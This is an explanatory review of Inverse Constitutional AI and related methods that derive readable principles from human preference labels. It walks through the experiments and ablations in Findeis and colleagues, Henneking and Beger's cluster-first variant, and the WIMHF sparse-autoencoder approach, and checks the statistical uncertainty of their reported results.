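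The judge that applies the finished constitution has instructions to follow the principles where they apply and to choose at random where they don't.

### One principle from start to finish

In one comparison from a test dataset, the prompt asks for a funny short story about a human and their pet. One response is about a cat that hides on top of the refrigerator and knocks down a stack of plates, and the other is about a dog that drags its owner across a park chasing a squirrel. The cat story is labelled as the preferred response. The dataset has nine more comparisons between a cat story and a dog story, ten about the colour of a t-shirt and ten about ice cream flavours.

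An LLM could write the principle "select the response that features a cat as the pet" from the story of Mr. Whiskers, and this principle appears in the published constitutions. The other pet stories lead to similar principles, such as "select the response that features a cat instead of a dog". These mean almost the same thing, so k-means should put them in one cluster. Suppose the random draw then picks the first version.

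The table shows what should happen in the remaining two steps to this principle and two others that an LLM could write for the same comparison. The votes are illustrative.

| Select the response that … | Correct | Incorrect | Not applicable | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| features a cat as the pet | 10 | 0 | 20 | 33% | kept, with a score of 10 |
| includes broken plates | 1 | 0 | 29 | 3% | discarded for low coverage |
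| involves a humorous pet-owner interaction | 5 | 5 | 20 | 33% | discarded, with a score of 0 |

The LLM that wrote the plates principle made a reasonable guess, and nothing in the comparison contradicts the principle. Only the other 29 comparisons show that it is useless.

Real votes are less clear-cut. One of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues published ranks the principle about humorous interactions third and the one about cats first. Both stories in every pair are meant to be funny, so the humour principle should not favour either. Presumably the LLM found the cat stories slightly funnier, or its votes matched the labels by luck. Such mistakes can enter the constitution because it has five places for only three underlying rules.

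### Labels that follow known rules

The pet stories belong to the first of three synthetic datasets, each with 30 comparisons and three rules. Findeis and colleagues call this dataset orthogonal because its rules concern things that neither people nor LLMs have strong shared opinions about. The aligned dataset's rules favor truthful, helpful and polite answers. The unaligned dataset contains the same comparisons with every label flipped, so the preferred answer is false, useless or rude. The researchers ran the whole procedure six times, using GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout.

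| Dataset | Judge without a constitution | Judge with a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Aligned | 100% | 92.2% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84.4% |

With the constitutions, the judge matched labels that it would otherwise have got wrong. But these datasets have no test split, so the algorithm derived the constitutions from the same 30 comparisons on which the judge was scored. The comparisons are also very repetitive. All ten about truthfulness ask for the capital of the United States, so one constitution for the unaligned data includes "select the response that provides incorrect details about the US capital". The coverage threshold would remove such a principle in a real dataset, but here the principle applies to a third of the data.

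The orthogonal results also reveal a mistake in the paper. Findeis and colleagues say one of the rules is to prefer green over blue, but their best constitution for this dataset has the judge pick blue. With this constitution, the judge matched 97% of the 30 labels. It could have matched at most 20, or 67%, if it had got all ten colour comparisons wrong. The labels must therefore have favoured blue, which means the constitution describes the data more accurately than the paper does.

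Findeis and colleagues also varied the length of the constitution on the orthogonal data. The judge matched 52.2% of labels with one principle, 75.0% with three, 86.7% with five and 90.0% with ten. One perfect principle would decide ten of the thirty comparisons correctly, and guessing at random on the other twenty would bring the total to about 67%. The judge did worse than that with one principle, probably because it didn't choose at random when the principle didn't apply, and its own preferences matched only 37.8% of these labels.

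### AlpacaEval with original and flipped labels

The first test on human labels used AlpacaEval, in which four people labelled each of 648 comparisons. Findeis and colleagues took the majority label and broke ties at random. In each of six runs, they drew 65 comparisons to derive a constitution with GPT-4o and another 65 to test it.

An LLM already agrees with most of these labels without a constitution, so adding one could hardly improve its agreement. The researchers therefore also ran the experiment with all labels flipped. They expected most real applications to fall between these two extremes. They later repeated the flipped experiment on the full dataset, split into 324 comparisons for training and 324 for testing.

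| Labels | Test comparisons | Judge | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |

On the original labels, the constitution slightly improved the weaker judge's score and lowered GPT-4o's by four points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o concentrated on the five short rules even where its own judgement would have been more nuanced. They consider the results roughly equal to the default judge's, with the advantage that people can read and edit the rules.

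On the larger test set, GPT-4o matched 61% of the flipped labels with a constitution and 34% without one. GPT-3.5 Turbo used the same constitutions in the smaller experiment and stayed below 50%, apparently because it could not consistently choose bad responses.

The gain is less impressive next to another baseline in the paper, which reverses the default judge's choices. With GPT-4o, this baseline matched 72.3% of the flipped labels in the smaller experiment, six points more than the constitution. In the larger experiment, it would have matched about 66%. The rule "pick the worse response" would therefore predict these labels better than the five principles did.

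It is also unclear how much the individual principles contributed. One flipped-label constitution included instructions to favour responses that lack depth and contain "incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules like these may make the model adopt an opposite persona and reverse its usual preferences even where none of the rules applies. If so, part of the 61% comes from this general reversal rather than from the specific principles. The experiment does show that the algorithm can detect when labels run against an LLM's preferences and describe this in words.

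The constitutions also worked for other models. The researchers gave two of Anthropic's models the constitution that had performed best on the flipped training data. On the test comparisons, Claude 3 Opus went from 24.2% to 58.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.9% to 59.7%. GPT-4o reached 70.0% with the same constitution.

The researchers also fine-tuned PairRM, a small existing reward model, on the flipped training labels. With so little data, it did worse than their method, matching 38.5% of labels in the smaller experiment and 50.0% in the larger. They concede that a reward model trained on far more data might beat their method. Each run of their method on 65 comparisons cost about $2.20 in API fees.

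Findeis and colleagues also applied the method to both halves of hh-rlhf, the Anthropic dataset that Kostolansky used. They derived constitutions from 100 comparisons and tested them on 1,000 others, using GPT-4o mini in every role. The judge with a constitution beat the default judge on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A constitution from one half did not work well on the other, which makes sense because the harmless response to a dangerous request is often an unhelpful refusal.

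### Two users and two groups

Annotators differ, and a constitution could describe the tastes of a single person. Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 choices and the other with nine. They derived three principles for each user, using a prompt that asked for very specific rules.

| Labels from | Judge without a constitution | User's own constitution | Other user's constitution |
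|---|---|---|---|
| User with 12 choices | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User with 9 choices | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |

There was too little data for a test split, so these scores measure only how well the constitutions fit the choices they were derived from. The gains are also small. The default judge already matched 10 of the first user's 12 choices, and the constitution raised this to just over 11 on average. For the other user, it added half a choice on average. Some of the principles have little to do with taste, such as selecting the response that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles".

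The second case study used PRISM, whose creators had noticed that annotators born in one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, while those born in another ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. They had not explained why. Findeis and colleagues took 30 comparisons in which annotators from the first group preferred Mistral's response to another model's, and 80 in which annotators from the second group rejected Llama's response.

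| Labels from | Judge without a constitution | Group's own constitution | Other group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that liked Mistral | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group that disliked Llama | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

Nearly all the constitutions for the first group favor concise, relevant answers. Those for the second group are more varied and often favor more detail. This could explain the first group's ranking, since Mistral's answers may have been shorter.

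The way the researchers selected the comparisons limits that conclusion. Mistral's response won in all 30, so any principle that matches Mistral's style will fit the labels, whether or not that style is why people chose it. Other annotators who preferred Mistral's answers might have produced the same constitution. Finding out what distinguishes the group would require including the comparisons in which its members rejected Mistral, and doing the same for annotators from elsewhere. Findeis and colleagues again used no test split, which they considered acceptable because they wanted to explain these choices rather than predict new ones.

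### Looking for biases in 13,000 comparisons

The largest experiment used only the first four steps. Findeis and colleagues generated and tested 400 principles on 1,000 comparisons, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They then selected by hand the principles that might indicate an undesirable bias, and collected new votes on 7,490 comparisons from PRISM, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and all 648 from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o mini wrote the principles and cast the votes.

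The table gives the accuracy of several principles in percent, with their coverage in brackets. An accuracy below 50% means annotators tended to choose the opposite of what the principle favors.

| Select the response that … | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7 (96.9) | 57.1 (97.1) | 52.2 (80.4) |
| contains redundant information | 35.1 (3.0) | 39.7 (12.8) | 44.7 (7.3) |
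| provides a numbered list format | 71.6 (17.7) | 62.3 (45.5) | 73.4 (12.2) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 49.1 (31.2) | 57.1 (11.4) | 58.6 (10.8) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 58.0 (46.2) | 40.8 (10.2) | 50.0 (2.2) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.1 (23.1) | 26.8 (9.6) | 30.4 (15.7) |

Findeis and colleagues interpret the top row as a bias towards verbosity on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The bias appeared on PRISM even though the dataset's creators had instructed the models to keep responses short. The 52.2% accuracy on AlpacaEval, from about 520 comparisons, could be due to chance.

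The wording of that principle is misleading, though. One response is unlikely to have been overly lengthy in 97% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The voting prompt told the LLM to vote even when unsure, so it probably picked the longer response. The row on redundancy supports this reading, because annotators mostly rejected responses that repeated themselves. They seem to have liked longer answers, many of which may have been better.

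The differences between datasets are easier to interpret, because the same LLM applied the same wording to each. PRISM, which covers controversial topics, is the only one of the three datasets where neutrality counted in a response's favour. On Chatbot Arena, annotators tended to reject neutral responses and prefer a definite stance.

The table also shows that the ranking score $C-I$ can place a less accurate principle above a more accurate one. On Chatbot Arena, the length principle scores about 705 and the numbered-list principle about 572, although the list principle predicts the label more accurately when it is relevant. On AlpacaEval the order reverses, with 23 for length and 37 for lists.

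Members of the same team later turned these scores into a tool for measuring the style of chatbots. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, multiply a trait's coverage by Cohen's kappa and call the result its strength. They set chance agreement at one half, so kappa becomes $(a-0.5)/0.5=2a-1$, and the strength equals

$$c(2a-1)=\frac{C-I}{N}.$$

This is the ICAI algorithm's ranking score divided by the size of the dataset, which makes results from different datasets comparable. On 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from mid-2024, with votes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest traits were structured formatting at 0.17 and verbosity at 0.16. Conciseness had the lowest value, −0.09. In the earlier bias experiment, the length principle comes to 0.14 on Chatbot Arena, which is close to the value for verbosity, given the different model and wording.

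The tool also shows that the preference for longer responses depends on who labels the data. On MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of annotator judged the same responses, verbosity had a strength of about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Feedback Forensics* suggests this may be because non-experts and AI models rely more on simple heuristics.

### What happened when they removed a step

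Findeis and colleagues changed or removed the steps in turn to find out which ones matter. They tested the changes on the three synthetic datasets and on AlpacaEval with flipped labels, with six runs each. The table shows the average agreement in percent.

| Dataset | Full algorithm | One neutral prompt | Five comparisons per prompt | No removal of duplicates | No testing or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
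| Orthogonal | 86.7 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 51.7 |
| Aligned | 92.2 | 89.4 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 69.4 |
| Unaligned | 84.4 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 31.1 |
| AlpacaEval, flipped | 66.4 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 40.8 |

Testing and filtering are the most important steps. When the researchers replaced both with a random selection from the clustered principles, the judge's agreement fell by 23 to 53 points and was below 50% on the two datasets with flipped labels. This fits the worked example, in which an LLM could not tell a good principle from a bad one by looking at a single comparison.

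Generating principles from one neutral prompt lowered every average. The drop was largest on the unaligned data, where an LLM has to propose rules that favour bad answers.

Leaving in the duplicates lowered agreement by seven points on the orthogonal data, barely changed it on the aligned and unaligned data, and raised it by four points on AlpacaEval. (The paper's prose swaps the orthogonal and aligned results, but its discussion of the causes mostly matches these numbers.) Findeis and colleagues suggest that the orthogonal data needs three unrelated rules, so repeating one of them wastes space. On AlpacaEval with flipped labels, the judge tends not to follow the rules, and repeating them may help. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases, because it saves money and makes the constitution easier to read.

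The data may not support these explanations. Agreement varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 17 points on the orthogonal data when duplicates stayed in. With six runs per condition, the seven-point fall on that data is smaller than its standard error of about eight points, and the four-point gain on AlpacaEval is about as large as its standard error. These results are consistent with removing duplicates having no effect on accuracy. By contrast, the falls after removing testing and filtering are four to six times their standard errors on three of the datasets and nearly twice the standard error on the aligned data.

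### The case against more clustering

In an appendix, Findeis and colleagues make several objections to Kostolansky's thesis. His definition of the problem leaves out the final check, in which a judge tries to reconstruct the labels from the constitution. His experiment with known principles needs a specially made dataset, and it tests whether the clusters are right but not whether the principles written for them are useful. They add that their ablation results make them sceptical that "more focus on clustering" would produce more representative principles.

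The first objection is sound, since principles that score well inside their own clusters can still fail when used together as a list. The second is a fair criticism of the experiment with known principles, but not of Kostolansky's scores on human labels, which measured whether each principle predicted choices, though only within its cluster.

Findeis and colleagues' scepticism about clustering has less support, because their ablation concerns a different kind of clustering. The step they removed merges principles that an LLM has already written, while a cluster-first method groups comparisons before any principles are written. Either kind of clustering could be useful even if the other is not. The appendix blurs this difference by describing Kostolansky's method as "first clustering principles", when he clustered comparisons.

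Another condition in the same table addresses the question more directly. The LLM read five randomly chosen comparisons in each prompt and wrote ten principles for them as a group. This resembles a cluster-first method with random clusters. Average agreement rose by about six points on both the aligned data and AlpacaEval, where it was the highest of any version. It fell by three points on the orthogonal data and by 15 on the unaligned data. All these differences are less than twice their standard errors, so they don't establish that reading several comparisons together helps or harms.

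Giving the LLM five unrelated comparisons at once did not clearly hurt, so clustering first to give it five that share a reason might help. One could test this by changing only how the comparisons are grouped before the LLM reads them, keeping the rest of the algorithm, including the votes and the filter. Comparing random groups, groups by topic and groups by known principle would then show how much good clustering could contribute at best. Findeis and colleagues did not run such an experiment, but they suggest combining principles from single comparisons with principles from groups to get a more diverse set of candidates.

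Kostolansky's finding that his clusters followed topics is a better argument against clustering comparisons than anything in this ablation. Even if bad clusters led to bad principles, the ICAI algorithm's tests and filters could remove many of those principles. Kostolansky's method had no equivalent step.

### The limits the authors acknowledge

Passing the filter does not show that a principle caused anyone's choices. In three of the six runs on AlpacaEval with its original labels, the constitution contained a principle favouring redundant or verbose responses. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule, but they consider it worth knowing about because a reward model trained on the same labels may learn to reward verbosity.

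Several constitutions may fit the same labels, which is an example of what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect and occurs throughout machine learning. This is particularly risky with demographic groups, because someone could pick the constitution that best fits a prejudice from several that are equally accurate. The researchers' software displays a warning about overinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

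Because of the same uncertainty, a dataset may be biased even if its constitution contains no troubling principles. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, such as those concerning gender or minorities, but they warn that their method could easily miss them. Such biases often affect only a small part of the data, and a prejudice that determined 2% of the labels would fall below the coverage threshold even if an LLM described it perfectly. Lowering the threshold would keep more principles that describe such biases, but also more of the principles Henneking and Beger complained about, which only make sense for one conversation.

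Findeis and colleagues also call their constitutions a lossy compression of the data, and recommend a conventional reward model to anyone who cares more about accuracy than understanding the result.

The last limitation listed in Inverse Constitutional AI is that agreement reveals little about a constitution when the LLM already shares the annotators' preferences. The measure is most informative for unusual preferences, such as flipped labels or a taste for lemon ice cream. But most developers want to understand ordinary preference data, where GPT-4o did better without a constitution.

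## A test of both orders by Henneking and Beger

Two Cornell researchers, Henneking and Beger, came closest to comparing the two orders directly. In January 2025 they published two modified versions of the ICAI algorithm and tested both on the same data. Improved 1 is bottom-up, like the original, while Improved 2 groups the comparisons before an LLM writes any principles. The two versions' accuracies differ by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the test sets are too small to show which is better.

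### Principles about hot sauce

When Henneking and Beger ran the original algorithm, many of its principles made sense only for the comparison they came from. One was to select the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The original prompt probably encourages such principles, because in it Findeis and colleagues ask the LLM to be specific and to look for differences in content, subject or topic.

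After this step, the algorithm can only drop principles, not rewrite them, so the first prompt limits how good the constitution can be. The hot sauce principle is unlikely to end up in a constitution, since its coverage is far below the 10% threshold. But it can displace a better principle when the algorithm draws one at random from each cluster. Suppose a cluster contains five principles about engaging with the user's interests, two of which name a particular food. The algorithm draws one of those two 40% of the time. The filter then discards it for low coverage, but the algorithm has already dropped the three useful ones.

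Clifford and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that the plain algorithm often produces principles with almost no coverage. They tested candidate principles on a small sample, dropped the poor ones, and had an LLM rewrite the borderline ones using comparisons where those principles had succeeded or failed. This raised the average accuracy of an LLM judge by only one point, to 65.5%. The over-specific principles may not lower accuracy much, perhaps because the original filter already removes most of them.

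### Improved 1

Improved 1 makes two changes. A new prompt asks the LLM for principles that generalise, and the algorithm no longer draws at random from each cluster. It keeps the principle whose embedding is closest to the cluster's centre:

$$i^*=\arg\max_{i\in C}\ \cos(e_i,\mu_C).$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of principle $i$ and $\mu_C$ is the average embedding of all principles in cluster $C$. Averaging keeps what the principles have in common and mostly cancels what is specific to each. A principle that mentions Sahawiq should therefore be further from $\mu_C$ than one that just mentions the user's interests.

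This only works if most of the cluster is sound. If k-means groups ten principles about sauces and recipes, the centre and the principle closest to it will also be about food. *Beyond Preferences* takes the five principles nearest the centre and has an LLM summarise them. This gives the method a second chance to fix the wording, which neither the original algorithm nor Improved 1 has.

Henneking and Beger tested the new prompt and the central selection only in combination, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

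### Improved 2

Like Kostolansky's subtraction format, Improved 2 is based on the idea that the reason for a label lies in the difference between the two responses. Kostolansky used one general-purpose embedding model, but Henneking and Beger expected different principles to concern different aspects of a response, so they chose a model for each.

| Aspect | Their example of a principle | Embedding model |
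|---|---|---|
| Content | "Do not give information on illegal activities" | all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose model |
| Style | "Speak in a kind and concise manner" | the style model of Wegmann and colleagues |
| Sentiment | "Do not agree on problematic claims and try to resolve them" | DistilBERT, a small language model, used for sentiment classification |

The style model addresses the problem that spoiled Kostolansky's clusters. Researchers often train such models to recognise whether two texts have the same author, but authors tend to return to the same topics, so a model can succeed by learning topics instead of style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controlled for topic using information about which conversation each text came from, and the resulting embeddings captured style more independently of content. The choice of sentiment model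 is less convincing, because sentiment classifiers usually detect whether a text is positive or negative, which has little to do with whether a response goes along with a problematic claim.

The method then works as follows:

1. Each of the three models embeds both responses in every comparison, and the method takes the difference. This produces three sets of differences.
2. K-means clusters each set separately.
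3. The method scores each cluster by how close its members are to each other and how far they are from other clusters. It keeps the best clusters from all three sets, making sure that no comparison appears in two of them.
4. Some clusters are large, so the method uses the same distances to pick a representative triplet of comparisons from each.
5. An LLM reads the three comparisons in a triplet together and writes principles for them.

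These principles replace the candidates that the original algorithm gets from single comparisons. The later steps, including the votes and the filter, seem to remain. Improved 2 is thus a hybrid, with the safeguard that Kostolansky's method lacked.

A possible weakness of step 3 is that distances from different embedding models are not necessarily comparable. One model may produce tighter clusters than another for reasons unrelated to preferences. A sentiment classifier, for example, is trained to place positive and negative texts far apart, so its clusters could score well even if sentiment had nothing to do with the labels.

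### How often a triplet shared a principle

To check the triplets, Henneking and Beger needed comparisons with known principles. They took 150 comparisons from the harmlessness half of hh-rlhf and five principles from Anthropic's original constitution. For each comparison, they kept the rejected response, had GPT-4o rewrite it according to one of the principles, and used the rewrite as the new chosen response. They used 100 comparisons for training and 50 for testing, with each principle equally common in both sets.

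A triplet's purity is the share of its comparisons that come from its most common principle. The five best triplets all had a purity of at least 66.7%, so at least two of the three comparisons in each shared a principle.

That is a low bar. If we draw three of the 100 training comparisons at random, with 20 for each principle, the chance that at least two share a principle is

$$1-\frac{80}{99}\times\frac{60}{98}\approx 0.505.$$

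So about half of all random triplets would pass. But five random triplets would all pass only about 3% of the time, which suggests that the clusters contained some information about the principles. Kostolansky had found almost none in his own test with known principles.

The data made the task easier than usual. Each chosen response was a rewrite of the rejected one, so the two differed mainly in whatever the principle had changed. The responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many other ways too.

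### Accuracy on three datasets

The second dataset comes from *UltraFeedback* (2023), in which GPT-4 rather than a person rates responses from 1 to 5. Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, and sampled pairs with larger gaps more often. They reasoned that a narrow win is weak evidence of the underlying rule and could lead to a wrong one. The third dataset is an unmodified sample of the harmlessness half of hh-rlhf. Each of these two datasets has 1,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing.

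An LLM judge read each test comparison with the whole constitution, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two results. They did the same with the irrelevant constitution used above as a rough baseline for Kostolansky's scores. The table shows the percentage of labels the judge matched.

| Dataset | Irrelevant constitution | Original ICAI algorithm | Improved 1 | Improved 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
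| Synthetic | 62.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Filtered UltraFeedback | 46.95 | 71.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| hh-rlhf | 56.6 | 60.65 | 60.55 | 60.75 |

The largest gains are on UltraFeedback. On hh-rlhf, all three methods score about the same, and only four points above the irrelevant constitution. Henneking and Beger attribute this to the subtle differences between the responses. In an earlier version of the paper, *Unlocking Transparent Alignment Through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction* (2025), they write that they struggled to guess the labels themselves.

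The study does not test a judge without a constitution, which is the most important baseline for UltraFeedback. An irrelevant constitution is a poor substitute because it may distract the judge from preferences it would otherwise apply. GPT-4 supplied the ratings and the filter removed the close calls, so a capable judge might match most of these labels by picking the better response. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did better without a constitution than with one. The judge might therefore score 76.2% or higher on UltraFeedback without a constitution.

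### Sampling error

A different set of 50 or 500 test comparisons would have given slightly different scores, so each accuracy has a standard error of the same kind as Kostolansky's scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two accuracies as $\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}$ if we treat them as independent. On UltraFeedback, the standard error is 1.97 points for Improved 1 and 1.90 for Improved 2, so the standard error of their difference is 2.7 points. The table lists the results of this calculation for all three datasets, in percentage points.

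| Dataset | Test comparisons | Improved 2 minus Improved 1 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | −1.0 | 4.9 | −10.7 to 8.7 |
| Filtered UltraFeedback | 500 | 2.4 | 2.7 | −3.0 to 7.8 |
| hh-rlhf | 500 | 0.2 | 3.1 | −5.9 to 6.3 |

All three differences are smaller than one standard error. The results are compatible with no difference between the two orders or with a fairly large one in either direction.

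Even these intervals are too narrow for the synthetic data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, and that they can include impossible values. For Improved 1's 94%, the usual interval extends to 100.6%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from about 84% to 98% for Improved 1 and from 81% to 97% for the original algorithm's 92%.

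On the larger datasets, the independent formula is probably too cautious. All methods faced the same test comparisons, and some of these are hard for any constitution. Miller recommends comparing the scores item by item, which reduces the standard error to

$$\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2\,r\,SE_1\,SE_2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Henneking and Beger don't report it, but we can work out how high it would have to be. For the 2.4-point gap on UltraFeedback to be significant at the usual 5% level, $r$ would have to exceed about 0.80. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the gap would still be well within the margin of error.

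The five-point lead of Improved 2 over the original algorithm is probably more than an accident of the test set, because it requires a correlation of only about 0.16, which two constitutions from the same training data would very likely reach.

The 2.4-point gap between the two methods could still be due to chance, because the LLM writes different principles on each run. Henneking and Beger report one figure per method and dataset, with no spread across runs. When Findeis and colleagues ran their unchanged algorithm six times on the larger flipped version of AlpacaEval, the judge's scores ranged from 59.9% to 63.0%, a difference of 3.1 points.

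Asking the judge each question several times would also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with a 164-question test, where averaging over repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Comparing the two orders properly would also require repeating the whole procedure, starting with writing the principles.

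### What else differs between the two versions

Even a clear win for Improved 2 would not have shown that clustering first is better, because Improved 1 and Improved 2 differ in more than the grouping. In Improved 2, the LLM reads three comparisons at once instead of one. The prompt, which appears in the earlier version of the paper by Henneking and Beger, calls for rules that explain "two to three of the grouped choices". It also specifies whether to focus on content, style or sentiment, while the LLM in Improved 1 gets no hint about what to focus on.

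Asking for a rule that explains two to three choices suits the measured purity, because if one comparison in a triplet doesn't belong, the LLM can ignore it and write a rule for the other two. But this instruction could help even without clustering. A rule that has to explain at least two choices can't be about Sahawiq unless at least two of the conversations are, so even three comparisons drawn at random would discourage over-specific principles.

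Findeis and colleagues' results with random groups of five suggest this effect could be sizeable. The random groups' gain on the flipped AlpacaEval labels was more than twice the gap between Improved 1 and Improved 2 on UltraFeedback, although that gain was also within the noise.

Improved 2 also uses a different selection of the data, because it takes triplets only from the best-scoring clusters. It may therefore leave most of the training comparisons unused. With five triplets, it would generate its principles from 15 of 100 comparisons. This might help by leaving out confusing cases, or hurt by missing principles whose comparisons don't form a tight cluster. Henneking and Beger did not run a control with random triplets and the same prompt, which would have isolated the effect of clustering.

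### Similarity to the true principles

The synthetic data allowed a second test, which compared the extracted constitutions with the five principles behind the labels. An LLM rated the similarity of each extracted principle to each true one from 1 to 10. The researchers then matched the two lists for the best overall fit and averaged the scores of the five pairs.

| Constitution | Average similarity to the true principles |
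|---|---|
| True principles | 5.8 |
| Improved 2 | 5.4 |
| Improved 1 | 5.0 |
| Original ICAI algorithm | 5.0 |
| Irrelevant constitution | 2.2 |

Henneking and Beger call the result for Improved 2 a significant improvement. But the true principles scored only 5.8 when compared with themselves, and they should have scored close to 10. Henneking and Beger recognise that this casts doubt on the LLM's ability to match and rate principles. They suggest that the low score may be partly due to differences in format, since some principles begin with "choose the response that" and others with an instruction for rewriting. This could explain the score only if the two copies of the true list had different formats.

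An advantage of 0.4 on an average of five scores is two points in total, which could come from one principle scoring 7 instead of 5. The ratings do at least separate relevant constitutions from an irrelevant one, but they don't rise consistently with accuracy. Improved 1 matched the most labels on this dataset, but its principles were rated no closer to the true ones than the original algorithm's.

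### Using the strength of a preference

A preference label shows which response won but not by how much. UltraFeedback's ratings include the margin, so Henneking and Beger added them to the prompt that generates principles in Improved 1 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, slightly above the 76.2% of Improved 2.

This three-point gain has a standard error of 2.7 under the independent formula, so it is about as uncertain as the gap between the two versions. If the gain is real, adding two numbers to a prompt helped as much as using three embedding models and selecting triplets. The researchers didn't try ratings with Improved 2, though combining them might have produced a larger gain.

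The test may also understate how useful ratings are. Their most obvious use is to tell clear wins from close calls, but the filter had already removed every pair with a gap of less than two points. The voting step also ignored the size of the gap, so a principle got the same credit for matching a choice between responses rated 5 and 1 as between responses rated 4 and 2. But many datasets don't include ratings, and in those that do, an LLM may have assigned them.

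### Using the constitutions, and the cost of making them

Henneking and Beger also tested whether adding an extracted constitution to the prompt improves a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B either five principles from the synthetic data or ten from UltraFeedback, and an LLM judge compared its answers with those of the same model without a constitution. On the 92 instructions with a clear verdict, the model won 46.7% of the time with either constitution, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Its answers were also shorter with either constitution. After correcting for length, the win rates were 52.7% for the synthetic constitution and 48.5% for the UltraFeedback one, so the test showed no clear effect.

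Beger and Henneking see more promise in auditing. In their poster, *Refining Inverse Constitutional AI for Dataset Validation under the EU AI Act*, they point out that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for bias. They propose that a company could show an auditor the constitution instead of the whole dataset. The constitution could still miss a bias that affects few labels.

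Improved 2 also becomes slow on large datasets. It embeds two responses per comparison with each of three models, so it needs six embeddings per comparison and about 250,000 for the harmlessness half of hh-rlhf. Henneking and Beger consider this a major drawback and suggest using a single embedding model and keeping more clusters.

They also note that none of the three versions can extract a rule that depends on the request, though annotators may want long answers to coding questions and short ones elsewhere. The topic clusters that frustrated Kostolansky could help here, since an LLM that reads only coding comparisons could notice that the longer answer usually wins. Improved 2 is poorly suited to forming such clusters because it subtracts one response from the other, which removes much of the information about topic.

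## Sparse features in place of clusters

K-means puts each comparison in exactly one group, although people often choose a response for several reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, WIMHF, that lets one comparison count towards several patterns. Like a cluster-first method, it starts from the whole dataset, before an LLM has written anything. It describes each comparison with a few features from a shared list, such as "uses headings and lists" or "refuses the request", then gives each feature its own weight for predicting labels. This is close to the sparse dictionary learning that Kostolansky had suggested. On average, 32 features captured about two thirds of the signal that a trained reward model could find.

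### From two responses to 32 features

WIMHF embeds both responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers for each, and takes the difference $e_\Delta=e_A-e_B$. Kostolansky's subtraction format was similar, but it needed the label to determine which response to subtract. Movva and colleagues choose at random which response is A, so the order of subtraction doesn't depend on the label, and they can compute the difference for a new comparison before anyone has judged it.

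They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another set of numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. In a sparse one, most of these numbers have to be zero. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the two steps are

$$z=f(W^{\text{enc}}e_\Delta+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}=\sum_{j} z_j d_j+b^{\text{dec}}.$$

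Each $z_j$ is the activation of one feature, and $d_j$ is that feature's direction in the embedding space. The function $f$ sets all but the strongest activations to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimize the squared distance between $e_\Delta$ and $\hat e_\Delta$.

WIMHF uses 32 features and limits the SAE to an average of four active features per comparison. The limit applies across a whole batch, so from 500 comparisons the SAE would keep the 2,000 strongest of 16,000 activations, perhaps seven from one comparison and two from another. The training loss also includes the error that remains when the SAE uses only its first eight features, which encourages those eight to capture broad differences and leaves finer ones to the rest.

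Activations can be negative. For a refusal feature, a positive value means response A refuses more, a negative value means B does, and zero means there is no difference. Most SAEs allow only positive activations. When Movva and colleagues tried this restriction, the SAE learned many concepts twice, once for each response.

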